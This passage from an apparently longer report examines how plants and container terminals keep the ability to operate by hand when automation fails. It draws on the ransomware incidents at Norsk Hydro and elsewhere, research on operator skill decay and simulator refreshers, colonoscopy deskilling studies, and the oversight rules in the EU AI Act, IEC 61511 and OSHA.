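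When ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, the furnaces and presses at its largest extrusion plant, in Cressona, Pennsylvania, still worked, but nobody knew what to make. Workers chose from more than 50,000 dies and relied on software to identify the one each order needed. According to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, employees phoned customers to ask for their orders again and printed them using old computers from storage. Salespeople put on safety gear and carried the sheets to the presses.

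By contrast, the attack barely affected the plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium. Its sales manager distrusted the IT system, so he had printed all the orders every Monday and put them in a ring binder.

Output recovered fairly quickly. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) puts the extrusion business's output at 70 to 80% of normal after one week, except in its Building Systems unit, which was almost at a standstill. By 12 April the business's output was at 85 to 90% by value, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12* (2019). Plants were still using many workarounds, and the company's finance chief said that keeping production near normal took a lot of extra effort.

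Retired employees came back to help. Molland told the Norwegian regulator that some machines had become so automated that nobody in the workforce had experience of running them manually, and that the retirees provided that experience. Other accounts describe more modest help. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) mentions the retirees' familiarity with the old paper system, and BloombergQuint reports that pensioners printed and sorted orders at Magnor in Norway. Molland thought headlines about pensioners saving Hydro were exaggerated. He didn't name the machines, so his account is weak evidence of how much manual skill the company had lost.

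### What manual working needs

| | Maersk's terminals, 2017 | Nagoya, 2023 | Norsk Hydro, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | At least a week without ship handling at Maasvlakte II; about two weeks for the group | Two and a half days | Six to eight weeks for most of the group |
| Work that continued | Limited work at the older Rotterdam terminal | Ship handling, up to about a day late | Extrusion at 50%, rising to 85–90%; most other production near normal |
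| What people used | Phones, messaging apps, handwritten notes | Printed instructions, staff who remembered the old methods | Printed orders, calls to customers, retirees |
| Reported cost | $200–350 million for the group | About 20,000 containers affected; four Toyota sites reportedly stopped | More than NOK 800 million |

The costs cover different things, so they don't show who coped best, but they suggest why a fallback is worth paying for. Idaho National Laboratory reports that a former Maersk executive put the company's total cost at $350 million, with only $30 million of that for recovery. Most of the loss apparently came from interrupted business.

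To work by hand, people first need equipment they can control without the failed system. Molland said that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" from its factories and that it made sense to put some manual controls back. Manual controls are much cheaper to include when a company buys the equipment. Auckland's port had to pay to convert 27 driverless machines before anyone could drive them.

Staff working by hand also need recent data stored outside the failed system. How recent depends on the job. A weekly printout was enough at Lichtervelde, but a terminal's list of container positions would be useless after a week. MLIT recommends backing up container data frequently and keeping software backups for longer. Software changes slowly, but the latest backup may already contain malware. At Magnor, Hydro lost the program that ran the production line. A similar plant in Denmark sent a copy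 on a flash drive, and the Norwegian staff ran the line with software in Danish.

Staffing is a harder problem, because automation has usually removed the jobs that manual operation requires. At Long Beach, three desks cover 32 stacking cranes. If the automation failed but the desks and cameras still worked, three operators could drive only three cranes at once, or about 9% of them. Driving all 32 by hand would require 29 more desks and 29 more trained operators on every shift. Terminals are unlikely to keep that many in reserve, so they have to decide in advance which cargo to move first.

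People also need to practise the work itself. Hydro had rehearsed its response to a cyberattack, and Molland said this helped it mobilise quickly. But a rehearsal in which managers set up a crisis team doesn't teach anyone to run a press manually. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) recommends that training include manual operation and simulated loss of both control and view, in which operators can neither command the equipment nor see what it is doing.

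### When stopping is the better choice

Jeffries and colleagues point out that the attack on Hydro did not directly affect its control systems. A refinery that lost its distributed control system (DCS) would be much worse off. In a control room, "manual" usually means that the board operator sets a valve through the DCS instead of leaving it to an automatic loop. Without the DCS, the operator can't do this and loses most of the readings. Field operators can still turn some valves and read local gauges, but they could hardly replace dozens of loops that make corrections every few seconds. The plant would normally have to shut down, using the separate safety instrumented system if necessary.

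The same applies to the column at Yokkaichi, where operators could take over from the learned controller only while the DCS still worked.

Companies sometimes stop operating even though their control equipment may be sound. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline in the United States halted all its pipelines to limit a ransomware attack that had compromised its office computers. Jeffries and colleagues report that the company took five days to restart safely and ten to regain full capability. It paid a ransom of about $4.5 million. Stopping may have been the cautious choice, since managers could not yet tell how far the attack had spread, but it interrupted all deliveries.

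A heavy-industry plant may have to keep working by hand for a while just to stop safely. Molland told Briggs that an uncontrolled loss of power to Hydro's machinery could cause severe accidents and that a sudden stoppage could release pollution.

Stopping an automated terminal is usually safe, but continuing the work by hand may not be. Workers sent into the yard to read container numbers or free a stuck vehicle would be among machines that could restart, at a time when nobody trusts the software. Managers would have to cut the power to each area before anyone entered, which would slow the work further.

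### Official advice

*Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators of critical infrastructure to "practice and maintain the ability to operate OT systems manually". The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued it with the FBI and two federal agencies that work on water and energy.

The other two agencies were the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy. OT, or operational technology, means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies also want companies to routinely test their standby systems, software backups and continuity plans, but they don't specify how often, or how much output a company should be able to maintain by hand.

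The 2026 advice from CISA's CI Fortify programme is more demanding. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it asks companies to plan to operate safely "for weeks to months" while cut off from other networks, and to practise switching to manual operation in case that isolation fails. Nagoya's crews worked by hand for less than three days. Hydro kept operating for weeks, but most of its machines still worked.

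A site can isolate its systems and still use automation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance with CISA and other agencies, tells companies to identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the essential service and make sure that set can run alone. An automated terminal could include its terminal operating system, crane controls and remote desks in the set. It could then probably move far more containers than a few operators working by hand. Any desk outside the set would lose control of its cranes, because the guidance's example plan cuts off remote access first.

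A learned controller that runs on a computer beside the plant, as Yokogawa's can, could keep working after the plant disconnects from outside networks. One that depends on a distant data centre would stop, and operators would have to take over the valves it controlled while also losing contact with suppliers and head office.

According to the guidance, isolation will still trigger some manual processes, and companies must consider how to work that way for an extended period. It recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one alone may miss something it shares with the others, such as a login server or a clock signal. It also recommends keeping a secure paper copy of the plan. At Hydro, the first warning to employees had to be handwritten because nobody could use a printer.

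## How fast do operators' skills fade, and what preserves them?

In experiments, people who had just learned to start up a simulated plant forgot much of the procedure within two weeks. Half an hour of practice during that time preserved a good part of it. Experienced operators probably lose their skills more slowly, but there is no reliable figure for how fast.

The column at Yokkaichi shows how much practice automation can remove. Operators had adjusted its valves every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. Over four years of continuous running, that would be about 140,000 rounds, though the real number is somewhat lower because the plant sometimes shuts down. If four shift crews had shared the work equally, each would have missed about 35,000 rounds.

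Most of those rounds involved only small corrections, and experienced operators probably learned little from each one. But the routine maintained their sense of how far to move each valve and how long the column takes to respond. Operators who joined after the controller took over in January 2022 may never have done the job, so they need the full training rather than a refresher.

### Why rarely used procedures suffer most

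A skill that an operator can't recall may not be lost. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, draw on a theory that learned skills stay in long-term memory but become harder to reach, because newer and more frequently used memories compete with them and the cues that used to bring them to mind may have changed. An operator who has spent two years with new screens might struggle to recall a procedure learned on the old ones, then pick it up again after a couple of attempts.

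*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, found that skills fade fastest when they involve many separate steps, a required order and a time limit. Skill at continuous tasks lasts longer. An operator lowering a container can see on the screen what to do next, but finishing step six of a start-up gives little hint of step seven. Most emergency procedures are sequences of steps like the start-up, and operators hardly ever use them.

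Airline pilots show a similar split between handling and thinking skills. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A column operator might likewise remember how to move a valve but be slow to work out which one to move.

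Hand skills do fade, though. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports that beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year. They dropped the needle a median of ten times, up from twice just after training.

### How much skill people lose

The best-known estimate comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by the psychologist Winfred Arthur and his colleagues, who combined 189 data points from 53 articles. They measured the loss as an effect size:

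d = (average score after the break − average score before it) / standard deviation

The loss of skill was close to zero immediately after training and reached 1.4 standard deviations (d = −1.4) after more than a year without use. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person after such a break does worse than about 92% of people did before it. Skills faded more on mental tasks and tasks that demanded accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks that demanded speed.

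A refinery cannot use these figures to decide how often to retrain its operators. The short and long intervals come from different studies, so comparing them also means comparing different tasks and people. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most with short breaks. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) finds faults in the design, measurement and analysis of such studies, and concludes that there is still no definitive answer to how much skill people retain.

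Skill loss is hard to measure because people relearn a task while researchers test them on it. In a 2013 experiment with a command-and-control simulation, individuals' scores fell by only 0.11 standard deviations (d = −0.11) after eight weeks. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* that a complex task can appear to resist decay because a long test gives people time to get used to it again. An operator with 15 minutes before a drum overflows may not have time to relearn the task, so the score on the first attempt matters most for emergencies.

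### Practice, testing or mental rehearsal

Frank and Kluge compared refreshers on a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. They ran three experiments with 80 engineering students each, 240 in all, and analysed the results of the 226 who had learned the task well enough. Each experiment used a different start-up procedure:

- **Fixed order:** 13 steps, with three minutes to complete them.
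- **Choice of endings:** the same 13 steps, then one of two endings, depending on a temperature.
- **Two sequences at once:** the same 13 steps, plus a few extra ones whenever a certain tank became too full or too empty.

Students also had to report the level of another tank every 50 seconds. They trained for two hours, finishing with four start-ups without the manual.

A week later, some students practised by starting the plant four times with the manual. Others took a skill test. They read that a small town's water supply depended on them, then had one chance to start the plant without the manual. A third group rehearsed mentally, by putting the steps in order and finding mistakes in written sequences on a computer. Each refresher took about half an hour, and a control group had no refresher. Two weeks after the original training, everyone tried to start the plant without help.

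| Refresher | Mistakes, fixed order (maximum 15) | Mistakes, choice of endings (maximum 19) | Mistakes, two sequences at once (maximum 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 4 (26%) | 7 (35%) | 7 (35%) |
| Skill test | 6 (39%) | 11 (60%) | 10 (48%) |
| Mental rehearsal | 6 (42%) | 11 (60%) | 9 (43%) |
| None | 8 (53%) | 13 (67%) | 13 (64%) |

These are averages for the first attempt. At the end of training, the group averages ranged from 11% to 27% of the possible mistakes. In the three experiments combined, students with a refresher made fewer mistakes than those without (p < 0.001), and practice worked better than the skill test (p = 0.001). There was no clear difference between the skill test and mental rehearsal.

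The mistake counts don't show how badly some start-ups went. With the choice of endings, the skill-test and rehearsal groups made the same share of mistakes, but the skill-test group produced 160 litres of gas on average and the rehearsal group less than one litre. Only one of the 18 students who had rehearsed mentally produced any gas. The gas appears only near the end of the sequence, so a student who remembers most of the steps can still produce none.

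In the fixed-order experiment, the control group, which had no refresher, also saw its output fall from 337 litres to 83. This drop overstates how much the students forgot, because the 337 litres came from each student's best attempt in training and the 83 from a first attempt after a break.

Practice had an advantage in this comparison because it included four start-ups, while the skill test included only one. Frank and Kluge still suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. That could be right for a plant that needs to check many operators quickly, but their results favour practice for a procedure in which a single mistake is dangerous.

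Their 2014 experiments had already suggested that operators need to carry out a procedure, not just answer questions about it, because performing it as a test preserved the skill better than a knowledge test alone. The 2022 review likewise reports that after refreshers that exercised only memory, people kept their knowledge but lost a moderate amount of skill. A plant could still use mental rehearsal between simulator sessions, since it costs little and seems better than nothing.

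### What changes under stress

During a real start-up, managers may be standing behind the operator. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, studied this kind of pressure using the same waste-water plant. Half of the students first did a mock job interview and counted backwards in steps of 17 while being filmed in front of two unfriendly judges in white coats. The other half did similar tasks without an audience. About half of each group had practised the start-up a week earlier.

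| Group | Gas on first attempt (litres) | Tank checks completed (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, no stress | 257 | 3.0 |
| Practice, stress | 276 | 2.4 |
| No practice, no stress | 127 | 2.1 |
| No practice, stress | 150 | 1.6 |

Practice nearly doubled the output. Stress sharply raised the students' levels of the hormone cortisol but had no clear effect on output. It did make them miss more of the tank checks, and practice did not remove this effect. The students may have concentrated on the start-up and neglected everything else, which in a refinery could mean failing to notice that a tower is filling.

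By the third attempt, the groups' output no longer differed clearly. This fits the idea that skills become hard to recall but are not lost. Trainers who let operators warm up before an assessment will therefore miss most of the problem. Drills should start without warning, and trainers should score the first attempt, including the checks on other equipment.

On a written test of the procedure, students who had practised did no better than those who had not. The test came after five start-ups, which may have reminded everyone of the procedure, so the result is weak evidence. Still, a plant that certifies operators by written exam could easily pass someone who would fail at the console.

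These experiments used students who had learned the task days earlier, and the stress came before the start-up instead of during it. Frank and Kluge say their results cannot be extended to breaks of months or years. Experienced operators have much deeper knowledge, but according to the 2022 review, experience slows skill decay and does not stop it.

### Crews and individuals

An upset usually involves several people. Arthur, Naber and colleagues trained 81 psychology students in 27 teams of three to respond to a simulated oil-rig explosion. In team missions, one student controlled the rig workers, another the helicopters and the third the boats. In individual missions, each student controlled all three. The students trained for five hours over two days and returned an average of 73 days later.

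Individual scores fell by about 54 points, or nearly half. When the students returned, teams that went straight into a team mission lost 93 points, while teams whose members each did a ten-minute individual mission first lost only 35.

Some of this difference comes from ten extra minutes on the simulator. But doing a team mission first did not improve individual scores, so what people practised also mattered. Running all the roles probably reminded each student what the other two were doing. Only ten teams started with the team mission, and no one has shown that the result holds for control-room crews, but it would be easy to apply. Each board operator could run the whole scenario alone on the simulator before a crew drill.

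*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* found no studies of refresher training for whole teams doing complex tasks. It describes an experiment in which trainers deliberately disrupted some teams' usual way of coordinating during initial training, and those teams performed best after a break. A refinery could try the same by cutting a radio channel or replacing one team member halfway through a drill.

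### Evidence from working plants

The process industry suspected for years that advanced process control (APC) weakens operators' skills. Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* quotes one operator who said that APC "makes good operators better and bad operators worse". The suspicion rested on gut feeling, so the Center for Operator Performance, an industry research group, commissioned James Henry of Lamar University to test it. The study found that APC can reduce operators' skills.

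This is the closest evidence on learned controllers, since APC also takes over routine adjustments. It shows that skills can decline, but not how quickly they do so at a particular plant or whether the decline would matter in an upset. A plant about to install a learned controller could find out by testing its operators' manual control on a simulator just before the controller takes over and repeating the test every few months.

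At a container terminal, operators get some of the missing practice by handling exceptions. In the earlier example of 25 cranes, a 5% exception rate gives the remote operator about 150 jobs in an eight-hour shift. If better automation cuts the rate to 0.1%, the operator gets only three, so a terminal would need to add practice as its automation improves. It should also record the kinds of exceptions each operator handles, because a hundred routine truck lifts may not prepare someone to land a damaged container in strong wind.

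### Does AI weaken doctors' skills?

Medicine has more direct evidence of what happens to skills after AI is introduced. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

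Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patient characteristics such as age and sex.

But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other things could have changed along with the AI. Zhou notes that it was unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find, and it had too few examinations to follow each doctor separately.

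A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
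|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly from before to after. The trial could still have missed a modest loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have offset a loss. Three of the six experienced doctors found fewer polyps afterwards, and three found more.

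Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

The Polish situation is more relevant to a plant, although the Norwegian study had the better design. An operator who takes over from a failed controller has been relying on it until that moment and doesn't have weeks of manual work to regain their skills. The operator has probably also had less practice than the doctors, who kept moving the instrument themselves while the AI only pointed things out.

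Even in medicine, evidence that doctors lose unaided skill remains limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, relies on the Polish study alone for evidence of this loss and classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing. Yet *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

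### Drills on a simulator

A simulator is the obvious place to practise rare and dangerous procedures. Live start-ups can go wrong, as they did at Texas City and Monaca, so they are a poor time for operators to relearn the steps. A refinery also couldn't drain its acid every few months just to give operators practice.

Without a good simulator, operators depend on whatever happens during their shifts for practice. Control Global's *Chevron rebuilds operator competency with new OTS program* describes this problem at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The old simulators kept crashing, so trainees sat at the live console and waited for something to happen. Many finished training with little experience of abnormal situations and were slow to make decisions. The refinery also lost production because it often had to delay a start-up until a properly trained board operator came on shift.

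Informal training can also pass on bad habits. *The Capability-Demand Gap In US Refining and Petrochemical Console Operations* warns that dangerous practices may become normal as workers teach them to the next generation. Overfilling the tower at Texas City was one such habit.

The 2022 review found that a simulator's physical realism mattered less for retaining complex skills than whether its tasks worked as they do on the job. So a plant with a limited budget should spend it first on making the simulated column respond like the real one. Shell's Nyhamna gas plant in Norway has two simulators and also uses them to test every change to its automation before installing it, according to ABB's *The Control Room Levels Up*.

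Practising one procedure repeatedly does not adequately prepare operators for faults that no procedure covers. Studies in the 2022 review found that people coped better with new situations if they had learned how the parts of a system affect each other. Beginners seemed to do best when they learned the steps by repetition first and how the parts interact second. An experienced operator might gain more from a drill with an unfamiliar fault than from another run through the standard start-up.

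### The cost of practising on the real plant

Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. At Yokkaichi, half an hour in every 12-hour shift would take up about 4% of the running time. The learned controller uses 40% less steam than operators did, so manual control uses about 67% more steam than the controller. Half an hour a shift would therefore raise the total by about 3%:

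0.042 × 0.67 ≈ 0.028

This assumes that operators are still as skilled as they were in 2022. If their skills have declined, practice will use more steam and may spoil some product, but they will also need the practice more.

Half an hour of manual control per shift allows only two rounds of adjustments, and the operator may have to hand the column back before seeing their full effect. One six-hour session every 12 shifts would use the same amount of steam and allow 24 rounds in a row, but people usually retain skills longer when training is spread over several sessions. For a slow column, a few hours every week or two may be a reasonable compromise.

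Operators can practise manual control most safely when the plant is steady and the automatic controller is ready to take over again at a limit agreed in advance. This would maintain their ordinary skill at adjusting valves but teach them little about handling upsets, for which they still need a simulator. At a terminal, remote operators could land some containers manually during quiet hours, in an area with no people.

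Rotation is another way to spread practice. An operator at a chemical plant, quoted in the 2022 review, said supervisors should plan shifts so that "everyone does everything regularly so that the knowledge doesn't get lost", but added that people could be away from a job for a long time despite these good intentions. Rotation also divides the available practice among more people. If a column needs manual adjustment only four times a year, each member of a crew of eight would get a turn once every two years, so they would still need drills.

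No study gives the right interval between refreshers for a particular plant, but the plant can estimate one. It could train a group of operators on a rare procedure, then test some after three months, others after six and the rest after twelve. The share of the training gain that they keep is:

R = (L − B) / (T − B)

B is the score before training, T the score just after it and L the score after the break. If operators take 40 minutes to steady a simulated column before training, 20 minutes just after it and 28 minutes six months later, R is (40 − 28)/(40 − 20), or 60%. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly they would have to steady the real column. If they would have only 25 minutes, they need a refresher before six months have passed.

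### Which old skills do operators still need?

Some skills are not worth preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without opening it.

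This is a fair objection to making operators practise everything their predecessors did. A remote operator at Maasvlakte II has no use for learning to drive a quay crane from a cabin, because the cranes there have none. But Chehade's account also describes a long period before the technology had caught up, when some patients still needed a surgeon with the old skill. A plant can tell whether it is in that position by looking at what its fallback modes require:

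| What fails | What people must still be able to do | What could replace the skill |
|---|---|---|
| The learned controller at Yokkaichi | Set two valves by hand | An automatic backup that can hold the column steady |
| A barrier during standby, as at Torrance | Recognise the failure and shut the unit down | An automatic shutdown triggered by direct measurements of the barrier |
| A pipe containing toxic acid, as at Philadelphia | Start the drain and the water spray within minutes | Detectors that start both automatically |
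| A crane's automatic landing | Land the container from the desk | A crane that can safely set down any load by itself |
| A terminal's planning computers | Work from printed lists and record each move | A separate backup system with recent data |

The plant should keep up each skill in the middle column until it has installed and tested the replacement. Even then, someone may need the skill if a shared fault disables both the original and its replacement.

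Manual work also builds the knowledge of the process that Bainbridge described, which operators need to diagnose faults even if they never operate the valves by hand again. ABB acknowledges that modern control rooms give operators fewer chances to develop this knowledge, and recommends building it deliberately, for example by involving them in improving the process. Operators could also practise on a simulator, pausing it to predict what the learned controller will do next and how the column will respond.

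## What do laws, standards and contracts require?

Rules for plants and terminals commonly require oversight, training and a way to stop the equipment, but few require companies to test whether an operator could take over from a learned controller in time. The most specific official advice is voluntary. The EU's rules on human oversight of AI do not apply yet and will probably not cover most process controllers. One of the strictest staffing rules is in a US dock contract.

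### Official advice on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which companies are not required to follow. It states that "humans are responsible for functional safety" but does not specify which humans. An owner could take this to mean the engineers who set a controller's limits or the board operator on shift when the controller fails.

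They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because these models can invent plausible but false information. A refinery following this advice would not ask a language model whether a unit in standby, like Torrance's, was safe to work on. It is less clear how the advice applies to Rosenthal's simulated column, where a separate program checked the language model's proposals.

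The agencies also want companies to limit AI's direct control of equipment without a human in the loop, which is how the controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili work. For such cases, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, and points at which a person must step in. They want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and they advise buyers to negotiate for the ability to switch off AI features. Operators at Yokkaichi can switch the AI off, but they have no conventional automation to return to.

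Another recommendation is to compare how often an AI system raises false alarms with how often real faults occur. A fault detector that checks a unit every ten minutes and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of its checks would raise about 43 false alarms a month. If the unit has one real fault a month and the detector catches 90% of them, only about one alarm in 49 would be real, and operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

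CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They mostly recommend helping staff understand the AI through training in how it works, clear procedures, and checking its outputs against other sensors or the operator's own senses. These measures should help an operator notice that a controller has gone wrong, but they give no practice at running the column by hand. The agencies say that keeping people in the loop helps maintain their training, but they do not recommend any amount of manual practice.

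### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output. They must also be able to override the system, or stop it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state", according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

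The requirement that a stop leave the system in a safe state suits process plants well. A stop button that froze every valve in its last position would be easy to build, but it would not make a column with rising pressure safe.

Article 14 mainly applies to the company that supplies the system. Article 26 requires the company that uses it to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the German engineering association VDE explains. Together, the two articles cover most of what meaningful control requires. Their main omission is the time an operator needs to act. An operator could understand the situation and have full authority and a working stop button, but have only two seconds to use it.

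### Does the Act reach a refinery column?

Suppose a refinery in the EU installed a controller like the one at Yokkaichi. The Act could class it as high-risk in two ways.

The first is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Oil refining, chemicals and ports are not on the list. A plant that treats natural gas is more likely to count as part of the gas supply, but its controller would also have to be a safety component. The Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A controller that runs a column every day hardly fits that description.

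The official draft guidelines also make the entry "a narrow gateway", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The European Commission says the entry covers, for example, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, but not tools that improve service quality.

The second way an AI system can be high-risk under the Act is through EU product-safety law. A distillation column is pressure equipment, which is still on the Act's list of regulated products. An AI system inside a safety device for the column could therefore be high-risk if the law also required an outside body to assess it. A controller that the plant adds later to save steam would probably not qualify.

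The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation is not a safety component. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, whatever its purpose, and this makes the boundary harder to apply. A supplier could say that its controller only saves steam and that a separate safety system would act if the controller failed. An inspector could reply that a runaway column of flammable hydrocarbons endangers people, and that the safety system sometimes fails too.

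The Act might apply more clearly to software that monitors the operator, because Annex III also covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A program like the one Abbas and colleagues proposed, which predicts when an operator is about to fail and alerts a supervisor, could fall under that entry even if the controller running the column does not.

Since February 2025, companies that supply or use AI have had a duty relating to AI literacy, meaning their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. The 2026 changes weakened this duty, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

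### Cranes and driverless vehicles

A terminal crane is machinery, and until 2026 an AI safety component in one could have made all of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply. The European Union has now moved machinery to a separate part of the Act, where most of those duties do not apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the change as a shift to sector-specific rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

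The new requirements have to reflect Article 14, so manufacturers will still have to design for human oversight. But the list the Commission must work from leaves out Article 26. Unless the Commission goes further, a terminal that buys a crane with an AI safety component will have no AI-specific duty to appoint overseers with the competence, training and authority to intervene. General workplace law would still require the terminal to train its staff.

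The Machinery Regulation has a more concrete rule for autonomous mobile machines, which would include driverless straddle carriers. It applies to new machines from January 2027. Any remote supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement, be warned of present or impending danger, and be able to stop the machine or move it to a safe position. These requirements would have helped a supervisor at Auckland see that a carrier had missed its turn, but the supervisor would still have had very little time to act.

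### The dates now in force

The Act's main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |

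Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a supplier that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. This rule is easy to apply to a mass-produced device but much harder to apply to a learned controller, which engineers train separately for each plant. The controllers for two columns could run the same software but have very different policies. The regulation does not settle whether those controllers count as the same model, or whether retraining one is a significant change.

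### When a plant installs or retrains a controller

For a process plant, older safety rules are likely to matter more than the AI Act. The main international standard is IEC 61511, which governs safety instrumented systems in the process industries. A learned controller that works through the distributed control system (DCS) is normally outside those safety systems, so the standard contains little about how engineers should train it. But the standard does limit how much a company can rely on the controller. A company can't claim that a layer of protection in its ordinary controls cuts risk more than tenfold unless it builds that layer to the standard's requirements.

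IEC 61511 also requires companies to check how often the plant needs its safety system and to compare this with the rate they assumed. This could reveal a bad learned controller. Suppose engineers expected one emergency trip every ten years, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred. The expected rate of dangerous failures is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or one in 1,000 years. If a new controller pushes the column to the trip point twice a year, the rate rises twentyfold to 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 per year, or one in 50 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed.

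The standard requires companies to train operators in what the safety system does and to analyse the effect of any change to the system before making it. US and British regulators treat the standard as good practice, although it is not a law, so a company that ignores it would need a convincing reason.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024). It separates AI that carries out a safety function from AI that could affect one indirectly, and from AI that engineers have isolated so well that it cannot. Most learned process controllers would belong in the second group, because a bad one causes more emergencies for the safety functions to handle. The report also sorts AI by whether engineers can show it is safe using existing methods, and includes a category for AI where they can't. It contains no requirements,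 but ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to supply them.

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has a legally binding rule on process safety management. It covers most processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid, so it would apply to a large butadiene column. The rule does not mention learned controllers, but its requirements for managing change fit them fairly well. Before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures, a company must record the technical reason, consider the effect on safety, update its procedures and authorise the change. It must also inform and train the affected operators before the changed process starts up.

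Installing a learned controller would clearly be a change of this kind. Retraining one should count too, even though the screens and valves stay the same, because the new policy may respond differently to the same readings. The rule's exemption for a "replacement in kind" is meant for things like swapping a pump for an identical one, though a supplier might argue that it covers retraining. A controller that kept learning while it ran would change constantly, and no company could review each version. The simplest solution is to freeze the policy between reviews.

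The rule's list of changes does not include staffing, so a company that installs a learned controller and then gives each operator twice as much equipment to watch might review the controller carefully but barely consider the added workload.

OSHA also requires refresher training at least every three years, and more often if necessary. Even for experienced operators, three years is a long time to go without practising a rare procedure. The company has to record how it checked that each employee understood the training. It could check with a written test, but Kluge and colleagues found that such a test can miss a lack of practice.

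A rule OSHA issued in 1992 also requires written procedures to state when an emergency shutdown is required and which qualified operators are responsible for it. Toledo adopted its procedure for when to shut down the crude tower only after the 2022 fire. A 2024 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule goes further and gives a qualified operator in charge the authority to shut down a unit that could have a catastrophic release. In 2026, safety advocates were urging the government to keep the EPA rule's stop-work provision.

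### Does keeping a job keep someone in control?

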